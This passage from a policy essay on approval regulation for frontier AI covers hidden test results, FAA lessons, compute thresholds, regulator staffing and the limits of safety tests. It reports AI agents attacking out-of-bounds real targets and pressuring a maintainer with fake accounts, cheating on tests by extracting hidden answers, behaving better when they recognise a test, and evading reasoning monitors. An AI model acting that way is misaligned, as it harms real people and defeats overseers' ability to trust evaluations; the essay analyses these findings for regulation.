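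Because companies must test more than they otherwise would, consumers start with less uncertainty about approved products. Under the earlier formula for S(t), a consumer whose uncertainty about an untested product starts at 4 might need a month of use to bring it down to 2. If testing for approval has already brought it down to 2, the consumer doesn't need that month. Consumers then switch to better products sooner and use them more. This can happen even if approval hardly improves the products.

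The theory leaves out most of the costs of regulation, as well as products that suddenly injure people. It also assumes that consumers can easily get the test results and believe them. Carpenter and colleagues warn that much of the benefit disappears if the public thinks a company has fooled the regulator or is colluding with it.

For frontier AI, this is a secondary benefit. A company can try a chatbot cheaply before committing to it, and will learn more about its everyday usefulness from the trial than from a regulator's file. But the company can't tell from using the model whether strangers could misuse it or whether its weights are secure. A hospital or government agency might be more willing to buy a model that officials had checked for these risks, but only if the checks were credible.

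### How a company can hide a bad result

Most of these theories assume that everyone sees the experiments. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this isn't entirely true even for drugs, since a company can have access to trial records that the regulator lacks. Henry and Ottaviani's 2014 draft of *Research and the Approval Process* also considers companies that strategically withhold information, but the published version assumes results are public.

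An AI developer can hide a test of its model more easily than a drug company can hide a trial. A drug trial involves the FDA, hospitals, doctors and patients, whereas a developer can test its model on its own computers in an afternoon without telling anyone outside the company.

Suppose the developer in the worked example secretly repeats a failed test and reports only the pass if it gets one. If the test's mistakes vary randomly from one attempt to the next, a dangerous model now has a 36% chance of passing at least once. The results look like this:

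- The developer's expected payoff rises from 5.3 to 5.6.
- The true risk among models that pass rises from 8.7% to 13.5%.
- Society's payoff falls from 0.8 to −6.9.

A small gain for the developer therefore does much more harm to everyone else. If the regulator suspected that every developer was secretly repeating tests, it would have to assume a risk of 13.5% and refuse them all, including the honest ones. Honest developers therefore benefit from inspections that let them prove they haven't done this.

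*Certified Safe* predicts false reporting because the model may be unsafe, the developer may want a faster approval, or a few embarrassing results may spoil an otherwise good application. Even a developer that reports every test it runs can avoid a bad result by testing gently or choosing questions the model handles well. Officials can more easily check whether a score is accurate than whether the developer tested the model hard enough.

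Companies also become less helpful once they have approval. Moore and Furberg found in 2014 that, for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further research within five years of approval. Some of the remaining research may have been delayed for good reasons, such as trouble finding patients, but a regulator of frontier models should still get the most important evidence before a model is released.

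### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

For the 737 MAX, Boeing wrote software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. An early version could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds. A single faulty sensor could activate it.

The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know how much MCAS had changed. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Airlines' manuals left out important information about MCAS. A bad sensor reading triggered the system in both fatal crashes.

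Delegation and deception were separate problems. The FAA delegated work partly because Boeing's engineers knew the plane best, and an AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. With more engineers, the FAA might have asked better questions about MCAS, but it would still have needed Boeing to disclose the changes. An application for approval that accurately describes an early version of a product can also become misleading after the company changes the product.

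Sometimes even the company doesn't have the information a regulator needs. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing, and Boeing could not produce a record of its employees removing the panel. A regulator would face the same problem if an AI developer kept poor records of its tests.

The FAA's safety record is good, but not as good as advocates of the aviation model have suggested. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths, which matches the number of passengers killed on American airlines from 2010 to 2024 but leaves out cargo flights. Two pilots died when a UPS jet crashed in Alabama in 2013, and three people died when an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas in 2019.

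The passenger record changed on January 29, 2025, when a regional airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. In November 2025, a UPS cargo jet lost an engine during takeoff in Louisville and crashed, killing its crew of three and at least 11 people on the ground.

The collision near Washington raised questions mainly about helicopter routes and air traffic control, so it is weak evidence about how well the FAA certifies aircraft. The Louisville crash is more relevant because part of the plane failed, but the plane was more than 30 years old, and age and maintenance matter as well as the original design. American airlines still carry passengers very safely on more than ten million flights a year.

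### Inspections and records

A regulator could make it harder for developers to hide tests by requiring them to register important tests before running them. Software could then record every attempt and send the regulator a copy of the record. Carpenter and colleagues mention public registries of clinical trials as a way to give consumers more information about tests. A registry for AI tests could be confidential and still let officials notice when a developer started a test and never reported the result.

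Developers could get around this by testing a copy of the model on another system. Inspectors would need access to the company's computers, records and staff, and the right to arrive unannounced. If only a few companies trained frontier models, the regulator could afford to keep inspectors at each of them. The inspectors would need enough expertise to notice a missing test, and might have to move between companies to avoid becoming too friendly with any one of them.

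Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every case. In the worked example, if the only penalty for secretly repeating a test is that the regulator refuses the model, inspectors would have to catch about half of the hidden tests to make cheating unprofitable. With an added fine of 5, they would need to catch only about 15%. A developer that expected to apply again would also worry about losing the regulator's trust, so the necessary rate might be even lower. But a company close to bankruptcy, or one that expected to win the whole market with a single model, would have less to fear.

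### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that inspectors would not think to look for. An engineer may know that a colleague repeated a test until the model passed, or that the company removed a safeguard after the inspectors left. *Certified Safe* recommends that stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in the AI industry be in place by the time approval regulation begins.

An approval law would give employees a clearer basis for complaint. Without one, hiding a worrying test result may be irresponsible but legal, and laws that protect people who report violations may not cover an employee who reveals it. If the approval law required developers to report every relevant test, hiding one would be a violation. The law would also have to protect employees who report a serious danger in good faith but turn out to be wrong, and override confidentiality agreements that stop them from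 speaking to officials.

After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA and extended whistleblower protection to their employees. This is a useful precedent, though legal protection doesn't remove the personal risk of speaking up. AI researchers often hold valuable shares in their company and hope to work for its competitors, so some will stay silent even if nobody can legally fire them.

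### Trade secrets

Developers will resist sharing information if they expect competitors to see it. An AI law would need to exempt training methods, unreleased models and the details of safeguards from freedom of information requests, as the FAA's rules do for aircraft designs and test data. It could also bar officials who review a company's application from taking jobs at a competitor soon afterwards.

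Too much secrecy would waste some of what the regulator learns. Other developers could use reports of a dangerous failure to check their own models, and the public needs some evidence to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. The regulator could publish most test scores and the reasons for a decision without revealing how the developer trained the model. Developers should also never be allowed to withhold information from the regulator because it is a trade secret.

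Other results would have to stay secret for security reasons, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone make one. The regulator could publish a short summary and let a few outside experts with security clearances read the full file. The experts could then tell the public whether the summary was fair, and Congress could question them if they thought it was not.

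## How many models and companies would need approval?

Inspections and close reading of test records take a lot of skilled labor, so they are practical only if a regulator has few models to study. *Certified Safe* argues that there would be few, because only the most capable models pose large-scale risks and only a few companies can afford to build them. It projected that training one frontier model would cost perhaps $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. With only a handful of applications, officials could study each one closely and still decide quickly.

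Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend on a market like this, with only a few large firms. The FDA oversees many drug companies, but far fewer work on any one disease. In such a market, officials can keep track of who is developing what, and the firms can afford staff to answer their questions. Carpenter and Ezell admit that nobody has proved that approval needs an oligopoly.

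The cost of staying at the frontier has grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But a law has to specify which models it covers, and most legislators have used a fixed number of operations, which stays the same as the frontier advances each year.

### How the 10²⁶ threshold selects models

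A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of text fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in per fragment, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion fragments, so the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses the number of parameters and the number of fragments before training starts.

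When Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, no known model had reached it. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order, which ended the federal rule, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both laws count fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the initial training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

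### How many models have crossed it?

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have passed 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A list that Epoch AI compiled around the middle of that year has only one other model above the threshold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and calls that estimate speculative. xAI's Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In September 2026 it was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of.

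Public estimates therefore put three models from two developers above the threshold. The true number is almost certainly higher, because companies now publish very little about training. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or other leading American models of 2026. In 2024 a training run at the threshold cost about $150 million, so Anthropic's spending in one quarter of 2026 would have paid for more than 60 such runs. Most of that money goes to other things, such as serving customers, but OpenAI, Google and Meta also have enormous resources. At least five American developers have probably crossed 10²⁶. A regulator could require developers to report their training compute, so it wouldn't have to rely on estimates.

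Epoch projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Its projection for 2030 was 235, with a range of 61 to 528. That works out to nearly 70 new models a year between 2027 and 2030. Epoch counts each large training run once, so it doesn't count DeepSeek-R1 separately from V3, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further to make R1. If major updates also needed approval, there would be more reviews.

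### Why a fixed threshold decays

*Certified Safe* relies on two trends measured in 2023 and 2024. Better training methods halved the compute needed for a given capability about every 8 months, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. In one year, the first trend cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, and the second by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.4. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about four. At that rate, a capability that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost $1 million after ln 150 / ln 4, or 3.6, years.

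The table follows a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

| Years after 2024 | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost of that capability | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $150 million | $150 million |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | $38 million | $106 million |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $9 million | $75 million |
| 3.6 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $1 million | $43 million |
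| 5.3 | 4 × 10²³ | $100,000 | $24 million |

The regulator would have to review many small developers only if it kept lowering its threshold to catch the same capability. *Certified Safe* warns that a regulator that left its threshold alone would end up regulating anyone with a few chips, but this mixes up the last two columns. After 3.6 years, 10²⁶ operations would still cost $43 million, far more than a hobbyist could afford. The million-dollar model would need only about a fortieth of that compute, so it would not be reviewed under a fixed threshold. The regulator's workload would still grow under a fixed threshold, but mainly because large companies keep spending more on training.

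More recent evidence suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves faster than every 8 months. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch's capability index, and Epoch estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released the following April, scores 149.7 with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a seventh of the compute after eight and a half months, or a halving about every three months. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GLM-4.7, a Chinese model released ten months later with a slightly higher score, gives nearly the same rate.

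Two pairs of models can't establish that compute requirements halve every three months. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and a later developer can save compute by training on a stronger model's answers, which works only once the stronger model exists. If requirements did halve that quickly, a $150 million capability would cost $1 million after 1.6 years. Falling chip prices would matter much less, since the cost would drop 16-fold in a year even if chips stopped getting cheaper.

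### Raising or lowering the threshold

Epoch's mid-2025 list shows how quickly the workload grows when the threshold falls. Only two of its models exceeded 10²⁶, but 33 exceeded 10²⁵. Those 33 came from 12 developers, including Huawei, Mistral and Aramco. Epoch couldn't rule out another 22. Three of the 33 generate video, an ability that approval gates are not mainly meant to control.

A higher threshold would miss important models. If Epoch's estimate is right, even a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed GPT-5, although GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4, which used more than seven times as much compute. The margins of error on the two scores overlap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 broke the pattern of each major model using far more training data than the last. Its predecessor, GPT-4.5, had disappointed people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told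 Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

A regulator could let the threshold rise automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would keep the workload small, since Epoch finds that in a typical year since 2010 only three notable models came that close to the largest, and it projects 11 in 2030. But training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a new model trained with as much compute as this year's largest would fall below the threshold in about 17 months, though it would be just as dangerous as before. Exempting it would make sense if similar models had already proved harmless, or if hospitals, banks and governments had used the time to improve their defenses. Otherwise, the only reason for the exemption would be that other companies had built something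 larger.

### Other ways to choose models

*Certified Safe* suggests tiers, in which developers face more scrutiny as their models pass higher thresholds. A developer might only have to report a training run above 10²⁴ operations, submit results from a standard set of tests above 10²⁵, and go through full approval above 10²⁶ or after worrying results. Tiers seem the best way to ease the conflict, because a mistake at the lowest tier means an honest developer has to fill out a form instead of waiting months. Someone still has to decide which results are worrying.

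Legislators have also used spending and revenue to decide which developers to regulate. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The final law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California's does. Officials can check revenue from a company's accounts, but a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded company that trains a powerful model before it sells anything.

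A spending limit also weakens over time. At the 2024 rates, the amount of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) that $100 million buys grows about fourfold each year. After 3.6 years, a developer could stay just under the limit and train with almost 150 times as much effective compute as at the start. The number of applications would stay fairly stable because increasingly capable models would be exempt from review.

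The most direct method is to test what models can do. Trump's June 2026 executive order, which sets up voluntary testing, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine which models it covers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A capability test would cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro and exclude a large but harmless video generator. Regulators can't use one to decide which models need approval before training, though, because there is nothing to test yet. A classified test also makes it harder for developers to predict whether the rules will apply to them.

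These methods work better together. Regulators could use compute to decide who must report before training, then use a cheap capability test to decide which finished models need a full review. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's law allows some adjustment by requiring the state to reassess the law's scope every year.

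### Models outside the regulator's reach

Some important models come from companies outside an American regulator's control. Over half of known large-scale models are American and a quarter are Chinese, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the Chinese share has been growing. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so Americans can download them without dealing with the developer.

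Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scores 152.7 on Epoch AI's capability index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier, scores 153.4. The gap in hacking ability is about the same. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on that measure.

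If a regulator refused to approve an American model because it was too good at hacking, an open-weight model with similar abilities might well appear about half a year later. The refusal could still prevent a good deal of harm, because software companies could use those months to fix the weaknesses the American model had found, but it would not keep the ability out of criminals' hands for long. These lags are between models that are already public, so an unreleased American model could have a longer lead.

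An American law could require foreign companies to get approval before selling access to their models in the United States, just as foreign drug companies need FDA approval. It could also stop American cloud companies from hosting unapproved models. Neither rule would do much about someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately. A compute threshold might also miss foreign models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, since Epoch estimates that each was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

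Strict rules could also push developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell expect countries where compliance costs less to attract laboratories and data centers, and they think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines because the harm can spread so widely. But drug regulation didn't become a race to the bottom. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States and then moved toward the American system, and many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter. Drug companies wanted American approval because it opened a large market. The same incentive should work on AI companies that sell access to their models, but it is weaker for those that give the weights away.

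### Detecting large training runs

A regulator must also be able to find developers that don't apply. Nvidia's H100, long the standard chip for AI training, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. *Certified Safe* gives a price of $30,000 per chip, so the chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion. Few organizations own that many, and renting them leaves records.

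Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies providing compute could notice a training run that its developer had not reported. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Rules for a few providers would therefore cover most of it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on these providers as well as on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

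This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google and Meta train models in their own data centers and would be reporting on themselves. There is also a great deal of computing in which a developer could hide a run. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's supply. The largest data center Epoch knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly four days. Counting chips would not reveal such a run, so the provider would need to know what customers were doing with the chips. A developer could also split its work among several providers, and only a regulator that received reports from all of them could add up the total.

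Detection gets harder as training becomes more efficient. The million-dollar model in the table, with 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, would need fewer than 800 H100s for 90 days. Thousands of ordinary customers may rent that many, and providers could not investigate them all. Monitoring compute should work well for the largest training runs over the next few years, but poorly for developers who reproduce older frontier capabilities at low cost.

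### Does the government have enough staff?

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The government bodies that test frontier models are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by the end of 2025 and had tested more than 30 models in about two years. CAISI, its US counterpart, has worked with a smaller team and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

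Each body has therefore managed about 15 to 20 evaluations a year. That would be more than enough if approval applied only to the few models close in size to the largest training run, but it is well short of the nearly 70 a year that Epoch's projection implies for a fixed threshold. An approval would take much more work than an evaluation. These bodies have mostly run selected tests with the developer's cooperation. An approval regulator would also have to study training plans, inspect security, check records and defend its decisions in court.

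Suppose each approval took a team of 20 people six months, or 10 years of staff time. Ten models a year would need 100 reviewers, which is about the size of the British institute's technical staff. Seventy models a year would need 700, half as many people as the FAA has for certification. The government could afford either, given that the FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products.

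Hiring staff would be harder than finding the money. *Certified Safe* reports that about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9% of all doctorate holders. In a 2020 survey, AI researchers ranked government below universities and companies for colleagues, growth and freedom to choose their research. The need for a security clearance may put others off. Under the proposal, applicants would run most of the tests and university researchers would help with particular projects, so only the senior officials would need rare expertise. This would require fewer staff, but the FAA's trouble with the 737 MAX shows the risk of officials depending on a company's own engineers.

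A shortage of staff could also affect the threshold. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator raise or lower it as technology changes, which is sensible because any fixed number soon goes out of date. But an agency with 60 reviewers and 40 applications could raise the threshold just to clear its queue. Congress could make that harder by requiring the agency to publish test results for the models it was about to exempt, and by tying its budget to the number of models that need review.

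## Are safety tests good enough to decide an approval?

Even a well-staffed regulator would need tests that distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the lack of such tests is perhaps the most important obstacle to approval regulation for frontier AI. Drug reviewers work with large samples and well-defined harms, but nobody has established reliable indicators that a model poses a catastrophic risk.

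### Why drug trials can support a decision

Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage, how often it happens and what it leads to. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a subfield of medicine studies the harm that cancer drugs do to the heart. Reviewers know where to look for most of the countless ways a drug could in theory go wrong.

Officials can also use ordinary statistics. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so officials can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A rate just under that limit could still mean many deaths once a million people take the drug, but officials can weigh that risk against the benefits. The limit should hold for later patients because they are fairly similar to trial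 patients, and because a liver works the same way inside a trial as outside it.

### Harms without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. A regulator of frontier models could list several routes to catastrophe, such as a model helping terrorists build a biological weapon, but it has no record of past cases from which to calculate their probabilities.

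Suppose releasing a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Release is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss could be from $100 million to $100 billion. Averaging the estimates would give a single figure, but nobody knows how much weight each expert's estimate deserves.

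Approval decisions are harder when officials can't list the possible events, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell think AI has unusually many risks and rewards that are hard to imagine. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they remember is the worst thing that can happen. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests to see whether institutions could survive bad times, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

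AI testers have had a similar experience. OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they had been exchanging messages. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, covered unintended communication between agents, and OpenAI had built another test based partly on the break-in. Testers can add a danger to the list once it has happened. That works for accidents the world can survive and learn from, such as the elixir poisonings of 1937, but it doesn't protect against an unforeseen catastrophe.

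### What each kind of test measures

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous. A high score is usually good evidence that it can, since a model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test has demonstrated the ability. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the best way to bring out the ability, or the model may have refused the task. OpenAI has corrected for refusals in some tests by counting them as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate. No equally simple correction exists for a model that deliberately does badly.

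High scores can also mislead when the model cheats. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's public summary, a condition that no approval regulator should accept.

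Some capability tests become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so that test can't show how much more capable the next model is. Other tests have to measure something harmless instead of the real danger. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which OpenAI's model predicted the outcomes of 21 unpublished biology experiments, and another in which it did simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. These skills probably matter for weapons too, but nobody knows at what score a model becomes useful to a terrorist.

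Misuse tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold when people ask for dangerous help. They can reveal weaknesses, but they can't show that none remain. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the odds that at least one of eight attempts would succeed would be slightly better than even. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a method that works once will often work again, and people share methods that work.

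Conduct tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. Conduct is the hardest of these things to test because a model's behavior can depend on small details of its situation and on whether it thinks the situation is real.

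Two conduct tests of the same OpenAI models produced opposite rankings. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, so OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than Sol. The institute's later figures put the rates at 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol. The scenarios differed, so both results may be accurate, but a regulator with only one of them would have been badly misled about how the models compare.

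### AISI's replays of its own incident

AISI developed its test after discovering, on July 28, 2026, that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had described its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

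*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers restarted the task from just before the model submitted its code, using a simulator in place of the internet. A model on a long task works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

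After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that this would harm real people. A regulator therefore can't learn much about a model's conduct by interviewing it.

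Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Each scenario included a cybersecurity challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver the attack | Main reason for stopping short |
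|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often if it were more capable or the target were easier. Results also depend on where the test starts. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the invented scenarios, but all three often did in the replays, which began with an attack already under way. A regulator who based approval only on the scenarios would have missed this.

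The researchers switched off some safeguards in their simulations and studied only cybersecurity tasks, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often customers would see an attack. The results do show that the original incident was not a fluke confined to one model.

### Models that recognize a test

AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested and told researchers so.

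A model can look better behaved than it is if it notices that it is being tested. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs. It came up far more often with the newer Anthropic models, which also attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether these models had become better behaved or better at noticing a test.

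But a model can also look worse than it is if it thinks nothing around it is real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real people. The researchers left it out of their replays for this reason, though they note that its attacks broke its instructions even if it was right about the simulation.

The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) made a more direct measurement in a few days of tentative work, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The researcher gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was one artificial task, but the result suggests that a regulator could get a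 much more flattering score from Fable 5.2 by making the test obvious.

OpenAI found the same trend in its own models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), according to highlights reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Testers mostly detect this recognition by reading that reasoning, so they may increasingly miss it. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz argues that steady scores mean OpenAI is losing ground if the tests are becoming more misleading.

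Current conduct tests can justify a refusal more easily than an approval. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models have also said this in real use. Good behavior is much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Six days after publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

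### Turning results into a decision

*Certified Safe* proposes approving a model if it meets every requirement on the officials' list, called the certification basis. Two of the five major challenges it identifies are writing a specific and complete list and designing a reliable experiment for each item.

In a safety case, the developer instead argues for one overall claim, such as that the model is safe enough to sell as a programming assistant. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A list is easier to apply consistently, but a model can satisfy every item and still be dangerous in a way that nobody listed. With a safety case, officials can object that the developer has overlooked something, although good writing can also hide a weak step in the argument. The two could be combined if the developer used a safety case to explain why the list is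 sufficient.

The easiest safety case to defend is that a model isn't capable of serious harm, but this argument applies to fewer and fewer frontier models. OpenAI can hardly make it for either of its GPT-6.2 models, since it puts both in its Critical category for cybersecurity. Developers of such models have to argue instead that their safeguards will work and that the model will behave well, and both claims are harder to test.

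Suppose the developer of Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, wants to sell it for security work on the open internet. Officials require that Juniper complete fewer than one unsanctioned attack per 10,000 tasks, not counting attacks that the developer's monitoring stops.

The developer runs 3,000 simulated tasks without a single attack. By the rule used for drug trials, the rate of attempts is below 1 in 1,000. Testers also plant 100 attacks to check the monitoring, which stops 95. With a sample that small, the true rate could be about 90%, so officials assume that one attempt in ten gets through. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, and Juniper appears to just meet the requirement.

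The reviewers then look at how the developer got these numbers. The 3,000 tasks came from 100 scenarios, each run 30 times. If Juniper's behavior depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has closer to 100 independent tests than 3,000. The limit on attempts would rise to 3%, and the final rate could be 30 times what the requirement allows. Juniper also wrote in 1,200 runs that it might be in a test. Excluding those runs, the limit is 1 in 600 even if the other 1,800 are independent, so Juniper fails again. It may also have suspected a test in some of the other runs without writing it down.

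The monitoring result is doubtful too, because planted attacks may be easier to spot than real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the model's behavior, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

Officials could ask for several thousand different scenarios, which would help with the sample size but not with Juniper's suspicion. The developer could instead make the narrower claim that Juniper will run only on a closed network and can't reach outside computers. Engineers can check this by inspecting the network, without trusting the model. They can also make mistakes, as Anthropic found when it reviewed four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet during supposedly isolated tests.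 But engineers are familiar with this kind of doubt and know how to reduce it with independent checks and a second barrier.

Even if Juniper met the original requirement, 10 million tasks a year could still produce up to 1,000 successful attacks. Officials can't determine from test results whether that is acceptable. They would have to decide how much harm such attacks do and how much the public gains from Juniper's work.

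### Should a gate wait for better tests?

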